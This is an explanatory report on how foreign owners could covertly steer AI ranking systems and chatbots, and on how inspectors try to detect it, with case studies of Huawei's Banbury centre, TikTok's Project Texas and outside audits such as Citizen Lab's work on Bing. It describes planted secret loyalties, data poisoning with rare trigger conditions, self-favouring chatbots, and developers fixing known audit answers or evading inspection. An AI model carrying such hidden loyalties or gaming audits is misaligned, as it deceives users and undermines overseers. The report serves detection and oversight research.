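# Detecting Covert Steering by the Owners of AI Systems Used Abroad

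## What covert steering is and where it can enter a system

Covert steering is a deliberate, undisclosed change to an AI system's outputs that serves the interests of the system's owner. The owner is the company or state that controls the system's training, settings and servers. Ranking systems and chatbots matter most. A ranking system selects and orders the posts, videos or search results a person sees; TikTok, YouTube and X depend on one. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, writes answers to questions. American and Chinese companies own most of the widely used systems and Russian companies own a few, so a large share of the world's users rely on systems owned in another country.

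The definition requires intent, which excludes accidents, even harmful ones. A feed that favours angry posts because they attract replies is not steering unless somebody wanted that result. The definition also requires non-disclosure, which excludes rules that the owner announces to the people they affect. A line in the terms of service saying that the company "may adjust" its rankings does not announce a particular tilt. Finally, the steering must benefit the owner, which excludes sabotage by outsiders. The benefit may be money, political influence or just the goodwill of the owner's home government.

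The parts also require different evidence. A tester can learn from outputs that a tilt exists and whom it favours, and public documents usually show whether the owner disclosed it. Proving intent nearly always requires evidence from inside the company, such as a memo, a settings log or a witness. Many tests therefore establish a tilt but cannot show that the owner intended it.

Steering a foreign public differs from steering a domestic one because the owner answers to another government, which can privately press it for favours. Courts and regulators in the users' country may also be unable to question its engineers or obtain its records. The owner can also limit a change to users in one country, so that journalists, employees and politicians in its own country who might object never see it.

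In October 2017, Facebook made a change of this kind in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka only, moving posts by publishers and other public pages out of the main feed and into a separate one. Nieman Lab's *When a Facebook test moves news stories to a separate feed* (2017) reported that traffic to the Guatemalan news site Soy502 fell 66 percent and traffic to the magazine Nómada fell 57 percent. Facebook had warned Soy502, but the chief executive of the Cambodian site Khmerload learned of the change from press coverage two days after it began. Facebook ended the test in March 2018 because users said they were less satisfied with what they saw, as Vanian reported in *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test* (2018). This was not covert steering, since Facebook acknowledged the test and gave a product reason for it, but it shows that a platform can change the news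 supply of six countries without changing it elsewhere. Publishers noticed because the drop was so large. Another Guatemalan outlet, Plaza Pública, lost 48 percent of its Facebook referrals at a time when political turmoil had already made its traffic erratic, so a loss of 5 percent would probably have gone unnoticed.

### How a ranking system orders what people see

X, the American platform formerly called Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, so its workings are unusually well documented. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the code for the "For You" feed. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, including some from accounts the user doesn't follow. Machine-learning models predict how the user will react to each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step mixes in advertisements.

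The ranking step turns the predictions into one number. For each post the system estimates the probability of a like, a reply and other reactions, multiplies each probability by a set weight, and adds the results:

score = (like weight × probability of a like) + (reply weight × probability of a reply) + …

The company picks these weights. In the set X published in August 2026, the reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). A post with a 10 percent chance of drawing a reply now gains 0.5 points, down from 1.35. Platforms change such weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed after the company's first code release in 2023. An owner could therefore hide a politically motivated change among many ordinary ones.

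After calculating the sum, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, for variety, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The code that Bekavac and Mayer examined multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75 by default, but X's live settings may override this.

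An owner would need only a multiplier like that to change what plays first. Suppose two videos score 0.50 and 0.47, so the 0.50 video plays first. Multiplying its score by 0.9 lowers it to 0.45, and the other video now plays first. Any factor below 0.94 would have the same effect, because 0.47 is 94 percent of 0.50. Both videos stay online and still appear in searches, and the uploader receives no notice. Where many items have close scores, a small penalty on one subject can greatly reduce that subject's audience.

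Inside the company, such a penalty would appear as a changed value in a settings file and, if engineers followed ordinary practice, a log of who changed it and when. Outsiders would see only a statistical pattern across many accounts, in which videos about one subject reach fewer people than comparable videos do. An owner could also stop the system from gathering certain posts. Those posts would never receive a score, so the later stages would have no record that they were missing. A filter leaves more evidence because it needs a label or a rule to act on. Retraining the prediction model on selected data would leave the published code unchanged and would show only in the training records.

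Published code is of limited help in detecting steering. X's release runs to about 615,000 lines, but Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points in the part that serves users where the code depends on a model, service, label list or setting that X did not release. The parts that decide filtering and ranking were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs. X's January 2026 release leaves the ranking largely to a trained model. Gregor Wiedemann, a media researcher in Hamburg, argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that preferences once readable in the code are now inside that model, which has learned from users' reactions that anger holds attention. Wiedemann thinks this suits Elon Musk, X's owner, but the same mechanism would produce the same tilt even if the owner had no political aims.

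### How a company makes and serves a chatbot

A chatbot has more stages, which Lin (2026) describes in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of writing. (These are not the weights in a ranking formula, which people set by hand.) An owner could shape the collection, for instance by leaving out a country's independent press. Evidence of this would be in the data records, if the owner kept them. It would be hard to find in the finished weights, because tampered training data leaves no obvious fingerprint, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity*. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up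 to 13 billion parameters. They are worried about an intruder, who would have to smuggle those documents in, whereas an owner could add them directly.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant with set habits and limits. People write sample answers or compare the model's attempts, and further training moves the weights towards the answers they prefer. An owner could reward evasive answers on a single subject. Lin stresses that post-training rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it can't be removed like a filter to reveal a neutral core. The main traces of such steering would be the instructions to raters and the sample answers. If the owner has released versions of the model from before and after post-training, outsiders can also compare them.

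The system prompt is a block of instructions that the owner's servers place ahead of each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. An owner can rewrite it without retraining the model. A rewrite leaves traces in the company's version history and in any copies of the prompt that users extract. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) describes one such change to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI's head of engineering said the change was aimed at "sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

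Many chatbots also search the web or a store of documents and add what they find to the model's input, a step called retrieval. An owner could demote or drop sources at this step with the same tools used to rank items in a feed. The citations under the answers would reveal this only to someone who collected enough of them to notice which outlets never appear.

Output filters are separate programs that block or replace an answer as the model produces it, sometimes visibly. Lin uses the official app of the Chinese company DeepSeek to show how filters and weights combine. The app interrupts or overwrites answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and DeepSeek's R1 model also gives refusals and party-line answers of its own. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so other people can run the model without the app and separate the two effects. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed system.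 R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared that reasoning with the final answers on the 99 most frequently censored topics in its data. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained far more of the topic's keywords than the answer did.

An owner can vary prompts, retrieval settings and filters by the user's location without changing the model. To steer one country through the weights, the owner must either serve that country a separate model or train in an activation condition, the circumstances in which a hidden behaviour appears. Separate models are no longer unusual. For example, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI planned to adapt for the government of the United Arab Emirates through post-training.

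### Four causes of the same answer

When a chatbot gives a thin, cautious answer about a protest movement, its owner may be obeying a law and saying so. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises that ChatGPT will mark every response from which the company has removed content for legal reasons, stating the type of information removed and why. It also promises that local versions will not change "the substance or balance of facts presented". Users can object to the law, but they know that something is missing. The Emirati project tests such promises, because one person who worked on it told Albergotti that the UAE hoped for a political line consistent with the monarchy's. A law in the owner's country also does not give notice to users abroad. Chinese rules explain many of R1's limits, but a user in Brazil would not know from those rules that an answer is incomplete.

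The thin answer may instead come from the training data. If most of the available text about the movement came from its opponents, the model's answers will favor their view even if nobody intended that. Lin points out that there is no value-neutral starting point to return to, because all training text carries the omissions of whoever produced it. An owner who discovers a convenient bias and leaves it alone is not steering under the definition, since nobody made a change, but an undisclosed order to cancel a planned correction would come very close.

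Steering can also protect a company's own name. Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and measured whether each company's models described their own maker more favourably than the other results would predict. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (total favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Alibaba's, Meta's and Google's models showed no clear effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) swapped the company named in otherwise similar questions and also found that Anthropic's Claude favoured its maker. But it found Google's Gemini slightly unfavourable to Google and OpenAI's GPT neutral, so the result for OpenAI depends on how the models are asked.

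Neither test establishes why. Finke and Casper offer three explanations: the company intended the effect, the company caused it by accident through other choices (such as training on employees' writing), or the model developed the tendency without anyone designing it. The effect is covert steering only if the company intended it and did not disclose it. Some reputation protection is therefore covert steering, but disclosed censorship and inherited bias are not. The cause is also uncertain in the best-known case of this kind, in which Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza.

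Covert steering can produce the same thin answer as a legal restriction or a gap in the training data. A tester who has only the answer can look for a legal notice, check whether models trained on similar data leave out the same information, and ask whether the owner gains from the omission. An omission that remains unexplained after these checks is grounds for suspicion, but proving intent requires other evidence.

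### Secret loyalties

Steering built into a model's weights can be more elaborate than leaving information out of its answers. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed tendency, intentionally built into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that actor the principal. The principal may be the owner, a single executive, or a foreign state that gained access to the training process. They distinguish secret loyalties from open ones, which a company includes in its published rules for the model, so critics can challenge them.

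Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two dimensions along which secret loyalties vary. The first is how widely the loyalty activates. A single phrase might trigger it, or the model might look for a chance to help the principal in every conversation. The second is the range of actions the model takes. It may do one fixed thing, such as omitting a particular fact, or choose whatever would serve the principal in the situation. The two dimensions can combine in any way. For example, a model might behave normally except on one territorial dispute, where it uses every means of persuasion it has.

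Random testing is likely to miss a hidden behaviour that activates on very few prompts. If the behaviour appears on one prompt in 10,000, a tester who sends 1,000 random prompts has about a 10 percent chance of triggering it. A 95 percent chance requires about 30,000 prompts, and the tester must still recognise the odd answer among the responses. A behaviour that activates broadly gives the tester far more chances to notice it, but each departure can be slight and different from the last. Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic political bias as the least worrying kind of tampering because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. Those evaluations do detect the bias, but they do not address the harder question of whether someone introduced it deliberately.

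### What an auditor may see

How much covert steering an auditor could find depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access, which opens part of the model's internals, and white-box access, which includes the weights and the model's internal activity. It uses "outside-the-box" for access to training data, code, documents and other records. Entering premises and interviewing staff go further. Inspectors of Chinese-owned technology have sought to do both, for example under Project Texas, TikTok's plan for oversight in the United States.

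| Access | What the auditor can do | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Question the live system, or run accounts on it, and compare results | Rare activation conditions; the reason for a tilt |
| Weights | Study which internal activity drives an answer; retrain a copy to bring out dormant behaviour | Prompts, filters and retrieval settings; a live model that differs from the copy |
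| Training data and records | Search for the examples, instructions or settings behind a tilt | Anything the owner withheld or altered |
| Staff and premises | Interview engineers; inspect running machines at short notice | Collusion among insiders; methods of evasion that nobody anticipated |

Outputs have an advantage over everything else in the table because they are evidence about the actual system, whatever the owner claims in its documents. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit for this reason. For steering abroad, outputs provide this evidence only if the auditor tests the version that the affected users receive. A query sent from California through a developer's connection is weak evidence about an app in Jakarta. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to them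 without fixing the underlying flaw.

Most real audits fall near the top of the table. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside evaluators, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. European Union law goes further for large platforms by giving approved researchers access to non-public data, but it does not explicitly mention source code, as Bekavac and Mayer note.

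An audit's value depends on its assumptions about the company's honesty as well as on its depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. The lowest involves a few weeks of testing and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors at this level take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. The second level takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors draw mainly on direct evidence but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The third level gives auditors continuous access, which would catch most concealment. Only the fourth, with inspections at short notice and tamper-evident records, is meant to withstand a determined deceiver. Brundage and colleagues judged it infeasible in January 2026 and gave late 2027 as an uncertain earliest date. The paper mainly covers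 safety and security, where the typical failing is carelessness. In covert steering, the suspect supplies the evidence, so the lower levels are much less reassuring.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well any test works: the detection rate, which is the share of real cases it catches, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases it flags. Charnock and colleagues, writing about tests for dangerous abilities, argue that deeper access and more time can improve both, because evaluators can use stronger methods and rerun tests that gave doubtful results.

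A high detection rate means little unless the false-positive rate is also known. When steering is rare, the share of accusations that are correct depends mostly on the false-positive rate. If a regulator screens 1,000 topics on a video platform and the owner has secretly suppressed 10 of them, a test with a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false-positive rate will catch 9 of the 10. It will also flag about 50 of the other 990, so only 9 of about 59 accusations, or 15 percent, will be correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the test would make only about one false accusation.

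Measuring either rate requires cases in which someone already knows whether a model has been covertly steered. Researchers can create them by planting loyalties in models and asking auditors to find them. Nobody has such confirmed cases for the conduct of real owners, and a test that cannot distinguish inherited bias from intentional steering will count every inherited bias as covert steering.

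## Inspection by agreement at Huawei and TikTok, 2010 to 2023

When the American software company Oracle began reading TikTok's source code in August 2022, Britain had been inspecting software from another Chinese company, Huawei, for almost twelve years. Huawei makes equipment that carries phone and internet traffic. This equipment does not choose what people read, so the inspectors looked for weaknesses that would let someone spy on a network or shut it down. They still faced the difficulties that an inspector of a foreign ranking system would, because Huawei supplied the code and controlled the process that turned it into a working product.

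### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei had supplied BT, a large British telecoms operator, since 2005, and the government suggested the centre after other operators began to buy from Huawei too. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

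In June 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee those services, objected in *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*. The committee described the arrangement as self-policing and recommended that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, employ the staff instead. A government review that December, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Review by the National Security Adviser*, rejected the change. Staff from outside Huawei would have had less access to its code and engineers, partly because Huawei had signed confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers. The review proposed an oversight board instead.

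The board began work in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and GCHQ made the final decision in any disagreement. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products mattered to national security. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering.

Most of the lapses the auditors found were small. In 2019, Huawei received three reports on low-impact flaws before the British side formally received them (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021) states that Huawei delivered six of nine pieces of requested hardware late in 2020. It also describes a contractual problem that restricted the NCSC's choice of products to inspect. This mattered more than the late deliveries, because an owner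 who can influence the choice can keep a compromised product from being inspected.

At the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that during that year they completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of equipment as an operator had installed it. The centre aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. Its staff built tools to scan the code because reading it was not enough. GCHQ had told parliamentarians in 2008 that with over a million lines it was "just impossible to go through that much code and be absolutely confident" of finding everything. The staff sent their findings to the NCSC, the operators and Huawei at the same time, except when a flaw was so serious for the whole country that the British side wanted time to deal with it first, as happened in 2019.

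In 2018 the inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, including default passwords and memory errors in parts of the software that outsiders could reach. They also found code that redefined safe functions as unsafe ones, which a scan that only looked for the names of banned functions would have missed. The NCSC suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

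The NCSC blamed these defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. The number of ordinary mistakes supports that view. But a default password left in the code through carelessness looks the same as one left on orders, so inspection alone could not show whether a flaw was deliberate. The several hundred findings do not give a detection rate either, because nobody knows how many flaws the inspectors missed.

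### Matching the code to the running product

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. A supplier could hand over clean source code and install a binary built from different code, so inspectors who read the source learn about the network only if that source produced the binary in use.

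To check the match, HCSEC wanted to compile Huawei's source code itself and compare the result with the version that Huawei's engineers in China had released. The two could differ as long as the inspectors could explain the differences. The board called such a match binary equivalence.

HCSEC first attempted the comparison in 2011 and failed because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. GCHQ told parliamentarians that another release of code in March 2012 should let the centre assess products fully, but the packages remained incomplete for years. Huawei had sent all of the code again by December 2017, and in 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board noted that all the new packages contained more code than before.

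Even with the full code, the comparison did not work, because Huawei could not reliably produce the same binary twice. HCSEC traced this to badly managed build systems. Machines held leftovers from earlier jobs, some compilers gave different results from the same input, and components with the same version number differed in content. A mismatch was therefore weak evidence of tampering, since an ordinary rebuild could also cause one.

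By early 2018 HCSEC could rebuild one product, a type of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that the operators did not have. By the 2020 report the total was eight product builds, but the board still called the work "a bespoke project" because Huawei's normal process did not produce matching builds. Britain's four operators were also running five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, which multiplied the work. Binary equivalence ensures that inspectors are reading the right code, but the board pointed out that it offers no assurance that the code is secure or well written.

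American sanctions then reduced the centre's role, not a discovery in the code. The sanctions led Huawei to replace American components, and the NCSC doubted that it could still give enough assurance about some of the new products. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying them, and the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

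### What CFIUS can demand

American officials dealt with TikTok through CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The Treasury chairs the committee, which includes members from several federal agencies and reviews foreign investment in American businesses. When CFIUS finds a risk to national security, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement, in which the investor accepts conditions. *Project Texas* (Perault and Sacks, 2023) explains that CFIUS then monitors compliance and can impose penalties. CFIUS can also recommend that the president block a deal or undo a completed one.

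These powers apply to investments, not to apps. CFIUS could act against TikTok because its Chinese parent, ByteDance, had bought the lip-syncing app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it with TikTok. According to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Orders Chinese Company ByteDance to Divest Its Holdings in TikTok* (2020), CFIUS apparently did not review the purchase before it closed. It began an investigation in 2019. If the owner of a foreign chatbot never invested in an American business, CFIUS would have no transaction to review.

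On 14 August 2020, after a unanimous recommendation from CFIUS, President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the assets behind TikTok's American operations within 90 days. The order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Musical.ly by ByteDance Ltd* (Federal Register, 2020), also allowed officials, until the sale was complete, to enter TikTok's and ByteDance's American premises on reasonable notice, copy their correspondence, audit their information systems and interview their employees. It cited "credible evidence" that ByteDance might threaten national security but did not describe that evidence.

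The government did not enforce the sale. A separate order to ban the app failed in court, President Biden withdrew it, and the two sides negotiated. A term sheet from September 2020, described in Axios' *Scoop* (2020), already offered one model: Oracle would check TikTok's source code and every update for back doors, and the government would approve the board of TikTok's American business. TikTok dates the start of its own oversight plan, Project Texas, to March 2021.

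The negotiations produced a draft national security agreement of nearly 100 pages. In Forbes, Baker-White (2023) described a version from summer 2022. It would have let government agencies examine TikTok's American servers and records with little or no notice, block changes to its moderation policies, veto senior appointments and order audits at the company's expense. In some circumstances, the agencies could also have made ByteDance suspend the app in the United States.

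Such powers could have given the American government its own means of steering TikTok. ByteDance's lawyers added a clause to stop officials from demanding changes to the recommendation algorithm just because they disliked what it recommended. A security committee of executives would have owed its first duty to American national security, as the executive branch defined it, and would have kept its work secret from ByteDance. Ama Adams, a lawyer who specialises in CFIUS cases, told Baker-White that the inspection rights were fairly typical but that this degree of allegiance was new. CFIUS generally keeps its agreements confidential, so the public might not have learned how officials used their powers. The Huawei board in Britain, by contrast, published its findings every year.

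### How Project Texas was meant to work

As the plan's first step, TikTok created a subsidiary in July 2022, TikTok U.S. Data Security, to separate out the teams that handled American users' private data, worked on the underlying software or moderated content. Perault and Sacks, who attended a company briefing in January 2023, report that the subsidiary's employees had to be American citizens or permanent residents and that the government could reject any candidate. TikTok would nominate an independent board of directors for CFIUS to review, and the board would report to CFIUS instead of ByteDance.

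Oracle would host the American version of TikTok, including the recommendation system, in its cloud. Data could enter or leave only through gateways, where Oracle would monitor the traffic with automated tools and human spot checks. Some data would still have to leave, such as messages from American users to friends abroad and American videos that people in other countries want to watch.

New code would also have to pass inspection. Oracle and a second inspector, approved by CFIUS, would read it in "transparency centres", sites where outsiders can examine source code without taking it away. Oracle would then add a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the code had passed, and software without the signature would not run. If Oracle found signs of a critical security threat, it would have one day to notify CFIUS.

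Oracle would then compile the app and deliver it to Apple's and Google's app stores. This avoids much of the difficulty HCSEC had in proving that Huawei's binaries came from the code it had read, because Oracle would make the binary itself. TikTok's March 2023 handout, *Protecting U.S. National Security Interests*, adds that the app could communicate only with inspected code in Oracle's cloud. That condition was essential because the ranking takes place on servers, so inspecting the app on a phone would reveal little about the ranking.

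The last part of the plan covered the models that recommend and remove videos. According to the handout, testers would confirm that the feed relied only on "content-neutral user behavior" and on recorded decisions to promote or filter videos, such as featuring the World Cup. It did not specify a test procedure, sample size or acceptable error rate. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Oracle began vetting the models in August 2022.

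### What TikTok had built by May 2024

*Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?* (Perault, 2024) compares the plan with what TikTok said it had put in place. It relies entirely on the company's statements, and TikTok partly funded the research centre that Perault directed.

| Part of the plan | In place, by TikTok's account | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Data Security | More than 2,000 employees, up from about 700 in January 2023 | The independent board; part of the human resources department |
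| Storage at Oracle | All American users on a version that ran in Oracle's cloud | Deletion of all older American data abroad; a protective "wrapper" around the app for extra monitoring |
| Code and models | Code review at four transparency centres; training on protected American data inside Oracle's cloud | Three more firms that TikTok planned to use as code inspectors; government review of risks that Oracle identified |
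| Oversight | Auditors for data deletion and cybersecurity; a switch with which Oracle could shut down the American app | The compliance monitor and the annual compliance auditor |

TikTok could not supply some of the missing parts without the government. It had nominated directors, but the government had not approved them. The two sides never signed the agreement, so the government had not agreed to receive Oracle's warnings either. Oracle could inspect the code, but the people meant to act on its findings independently of ByteDance were not in place.

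TikTok also told Perault that U.S. Data Security staff deployed all software updates. If Oracle did not compile those updates first, this arrangement was weaker than the original plan, because TikTok's own employees controlled the step between the reviewed code and the running product.

### Three ways to tilt the feed

Suppose ByteDance wanted Americans to see fewer videos about a protest in Hong Kong. It could write a rule into the code, train the recommendation model on doctored data, or tell moderators to remove the videos.

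Code inspection works best at finding steering that is written as an explicit rule. A multiplier that lowers the scores of videos on one subject needs an instruction somewhere in the software and a label or word list to identify the videos, and a reviewer can search for both. The reviewer can compare each update with the previous version and focus on the lines that changed. Signed copies of each version would preserve the evidence for later investigators.

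Reviewers could still miss the rule. Security experts cited in CyberScoop's *Inside TikTok’s proposal to address US national security concerns* estimated that TikTok's code might exceed a million lines, about the size at which GCHQ had said that certainty was impossible. The code might refer to the subject only as category 4172 and define that number in another file. If the multiplier were stored in a settings file, reviewers would also need the live settings and a record of every change to them.

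A bias that a model has learned from its training data is much harder to detect by reading the code. The code of a recommendation model mainly describes arithmetic that combines information about a video and a viewer with a large set of learned numbers to produce a prediction. That arithmetic can be identical in a fair model and a biased one. Only the learned numbers differ, and a reviewer cannot read a political instruction in them.

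Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people watched videos about the protest and 600 watched to the end. A model trained on the complete records would learn a completion rate of about 60 percent. If someone deleted half of the completed views from the training data, 300 completed and 400 abandoned views would remain, and the model would learn a rate of about 43 percent. The points that the ranking formula awards for predicted completion would fall by more than a quarter, even though the ranking code had not changed. Reviewers might find the program that deleted the views if it ran inside the inspected system, but the system would contain no such program if the data arrived already edited.

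Detecting the tilt requires access to the data and the trained model. Reviewers could check the training records against the original viewing logs, retrain the model on the complete records, or give it pairs of videos that differ only in subject. Project Texas would have made this easier by keeping training on protected American data inside Oracle's cloud. A TikTok official told CyberScoop that Oracle could examine the models as well as the software, and would check that a model for removing videos with "too much skin" was not also removing criticism of China.

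Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that recommendation systems change constantly. A test result may describe a model that TikTok has already replaced, so the reviewers would have to repeat their tests for as long as the app ran. They would also have difficulty determining what an untampered result looks like. If American viewers tend to skip videos about Hong Kong, a model that learns only from their behaviour will show fewer of them without breaking TikTok's promise of content-neutral ranking. Comparing the results with TikTok abroad would not establish whether someone had tampered with the American system, because that system could not train on large parts of TikTok's global data and might differ for that reason alone.

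A moderator's decision may leave no trace in the code or the model. The evidence would be in the removal records, the instructions to staff and the staff's memories of those instructions. TikTok promised that auditors could examine every removal, and in December 2022 it set up an American team to oversee moderation. A single removal would prove little, since moderation rules leave room for judgement, but an auditor could compare how often moderators took down videos on different sides of a dispute. The auditor would also need records of videos that staff had kept out of the feed without removing them.

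The division of moderation work left a larger gap. Only U.S. Data Security employees could moderate private material such as direct messages, but in May 2024 TikTok employees elsewhere could still moderate public videos, which make up the feed. That division protects Americans' private data but does much less to prevent steering. In 2019, The Guardian reported that TikTok's past moderation appeared to follow Beijing's foreign policy, and TikTok said it had since changed its guidelines.

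### The dispute over the plan

TikTok presented Project Texas as a system that did not depend on the company's good faith. Sacks told CyberScoop that under the plan "you don't have to trust TikTok or the Chinese government", because American officials would have the final oversight. TikTok expected to spend $1.5 billion to set up the subsidiary and between $700 million and $1 billion a year to run it. In its 2024 court petition, TikTok said it had already spent more than $2 billion and had agreed to let the government suspend the app if it broke certain obligations. It had accepted far more supervision than any American platform faced. If TikTok broke its public promises, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deceiving consumers.

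Kitchen thought the plan did not solve the main problem, because Chinese law requires Chinese companies to hand over data to their government wherever they operate. Senator Marco Rubio argued that no agreement could work while ByteDance owned the app. Pellaeon Lin of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, objected that engineers could still find ways around the gateways, just as people find ways around China's internet censorship, so Oracle would have to keep looking for new methods of evasion. The plan also relied heavily on Oracle, which would be inspecting one of its own cloud customers. Britain had accepted a similar conflict of interest when Huawei paid for HCSEC, but there a government agency supervised the inspectors.

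The critics' best evidence came from reports of data access. In June 2022 BuzzFeed reported that ByteDance employees in China had repeatedly obtained private data about American users while TikTok was promising to move such data to the United States. TikTok replied that it was already addressing access from outside the United States. Later that year Forbes revealed that employees had used internal data to track journalists to try to find their sources.

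The two reports show that employees could reach and misuse sensitive data while the company was publicly offering assurances. This makes TikTok's account of the later controls less persuasive, and most of what outsiders knew about those controls came from TikTok. Neither report is evidence of steering, however, and BuzzFeed's does not show that the completed barrier failed, because it came before October 2022, when TikTok says it cut off access to Oracle's cloud for everyone outside U.S. Data Security. The older data still abroad in May 2024 was another weakness.

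In March 2023 CFIUS demanded that ByteDance sell TikTok or face a ban. According to TikTok's account in the Dayton Daily News, a senior Treasury official told the company that the draft agreement was insufficient and that a solution would require a sale and moving the source code out of China. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) later argued in court that the agreement was inadequate, in a case over the 2024 sale law, which preceded the 2026 joint venture. Perault expected a buyer to drop Project Texas, which was expensive and slowed the app, and instead reassure the government with American owners and managers.

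## Testing ranking systems from outside, 2020 to 2026

Project Texas needed TikTok's cooperation at every step. Researchers can also test a ranking system without its owner's permission, because they need only its outputs. They usually run a differential test, which changes one thing, such as the platform or the user's country, and compares the results. The comparison is evidence of steering only if nothing else that affects the results changed, and most disputes over these tests are about whether that condition was met.

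### What each comparison holds constant

A cross-platform test compares the material on one topic on two platforms. The researcher can also choose the same dates for both, but the users still differ in age, country and interests. Yuan and Chang (2026) analysed about 2 million TikTok videos and 1.1 million Instagram posts from the 2024 American election and found that the amount of moral language around the same issues differed sharply between the platforms. They attributed this to the audiences, the design of the platforms and partisan framing. Material on the same subject can therefore differ greatly between two platforms even if neither owner has interfered.

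In a cross-country test, researchers send the same query to the same service from different countries. This keeps the owner, the query and usually most of the software the same. Local laws and users' habits still vary, and search engines learn from those habits.

In a sock-puppet test, researchers create accounts and run them from a script. Two accounts can share an age, a location and a viewing routine and differ only in the political videos they watch at the start. Unlike the other designs, this controls the user's behaviour, but it does not control what other people upload, so a feed may lean towards one party because that party's supporters post more.

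An invented example shows how much these differences can matter. Platform A has 2 million users and 12,000 posts about a protest movement, 8,000 of them from before Platform B existed. B has 1 million users and 800 posts about the movement. Since B launched, A's users over 25 have written 2.5 posts about it per 1,000 people, and its younger users have written 0.5. Three quarters of A's users are over 25, compared with only a quarter of B's.

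| Comparison (invented numbers) | Platform A | Platform B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts ever made | 12,000 | 800 | 15 to 1 |
| Posts since B's launch | 4,000 | 800 | 5 to 1 |
| The same posts, per 1,000 users | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 to 1 |
| A's rate if its users had B's ages | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 to 1 |

The corrections account for most of the 15 to 1 gap that looked like censorship. They leave B with 20 percent fewer posts than we would expect for its audience. Suppression might explain that shortfall, but so might differences that nobody has measured, such as the users' nationalities.

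### Bing's missing suggestions

Microsoft censors its search engine, Bing, in mainland China to comply with Chinese law. Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) investigated whether this censorship also affected people in North America. It tested autosuggestions, the phrases that a search engine offers as someone types.

In December 2021 the researchers collected the names of people with well-read Wikipedia articles, 97,698 in English letters and 7,186 in Chinese characters. They typed each name into Bing without its last letter, in full, and with a space after it. They counted a name as censored if Bing never suggested it and Bing's own data showed at least 35 searches for it in that region over the previous six months. This threshold excluded names that were missing only because few people searched for them. The researchers could not rank countries by the number of censored names, because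 a region with more Bing users would have more names above the threshold.

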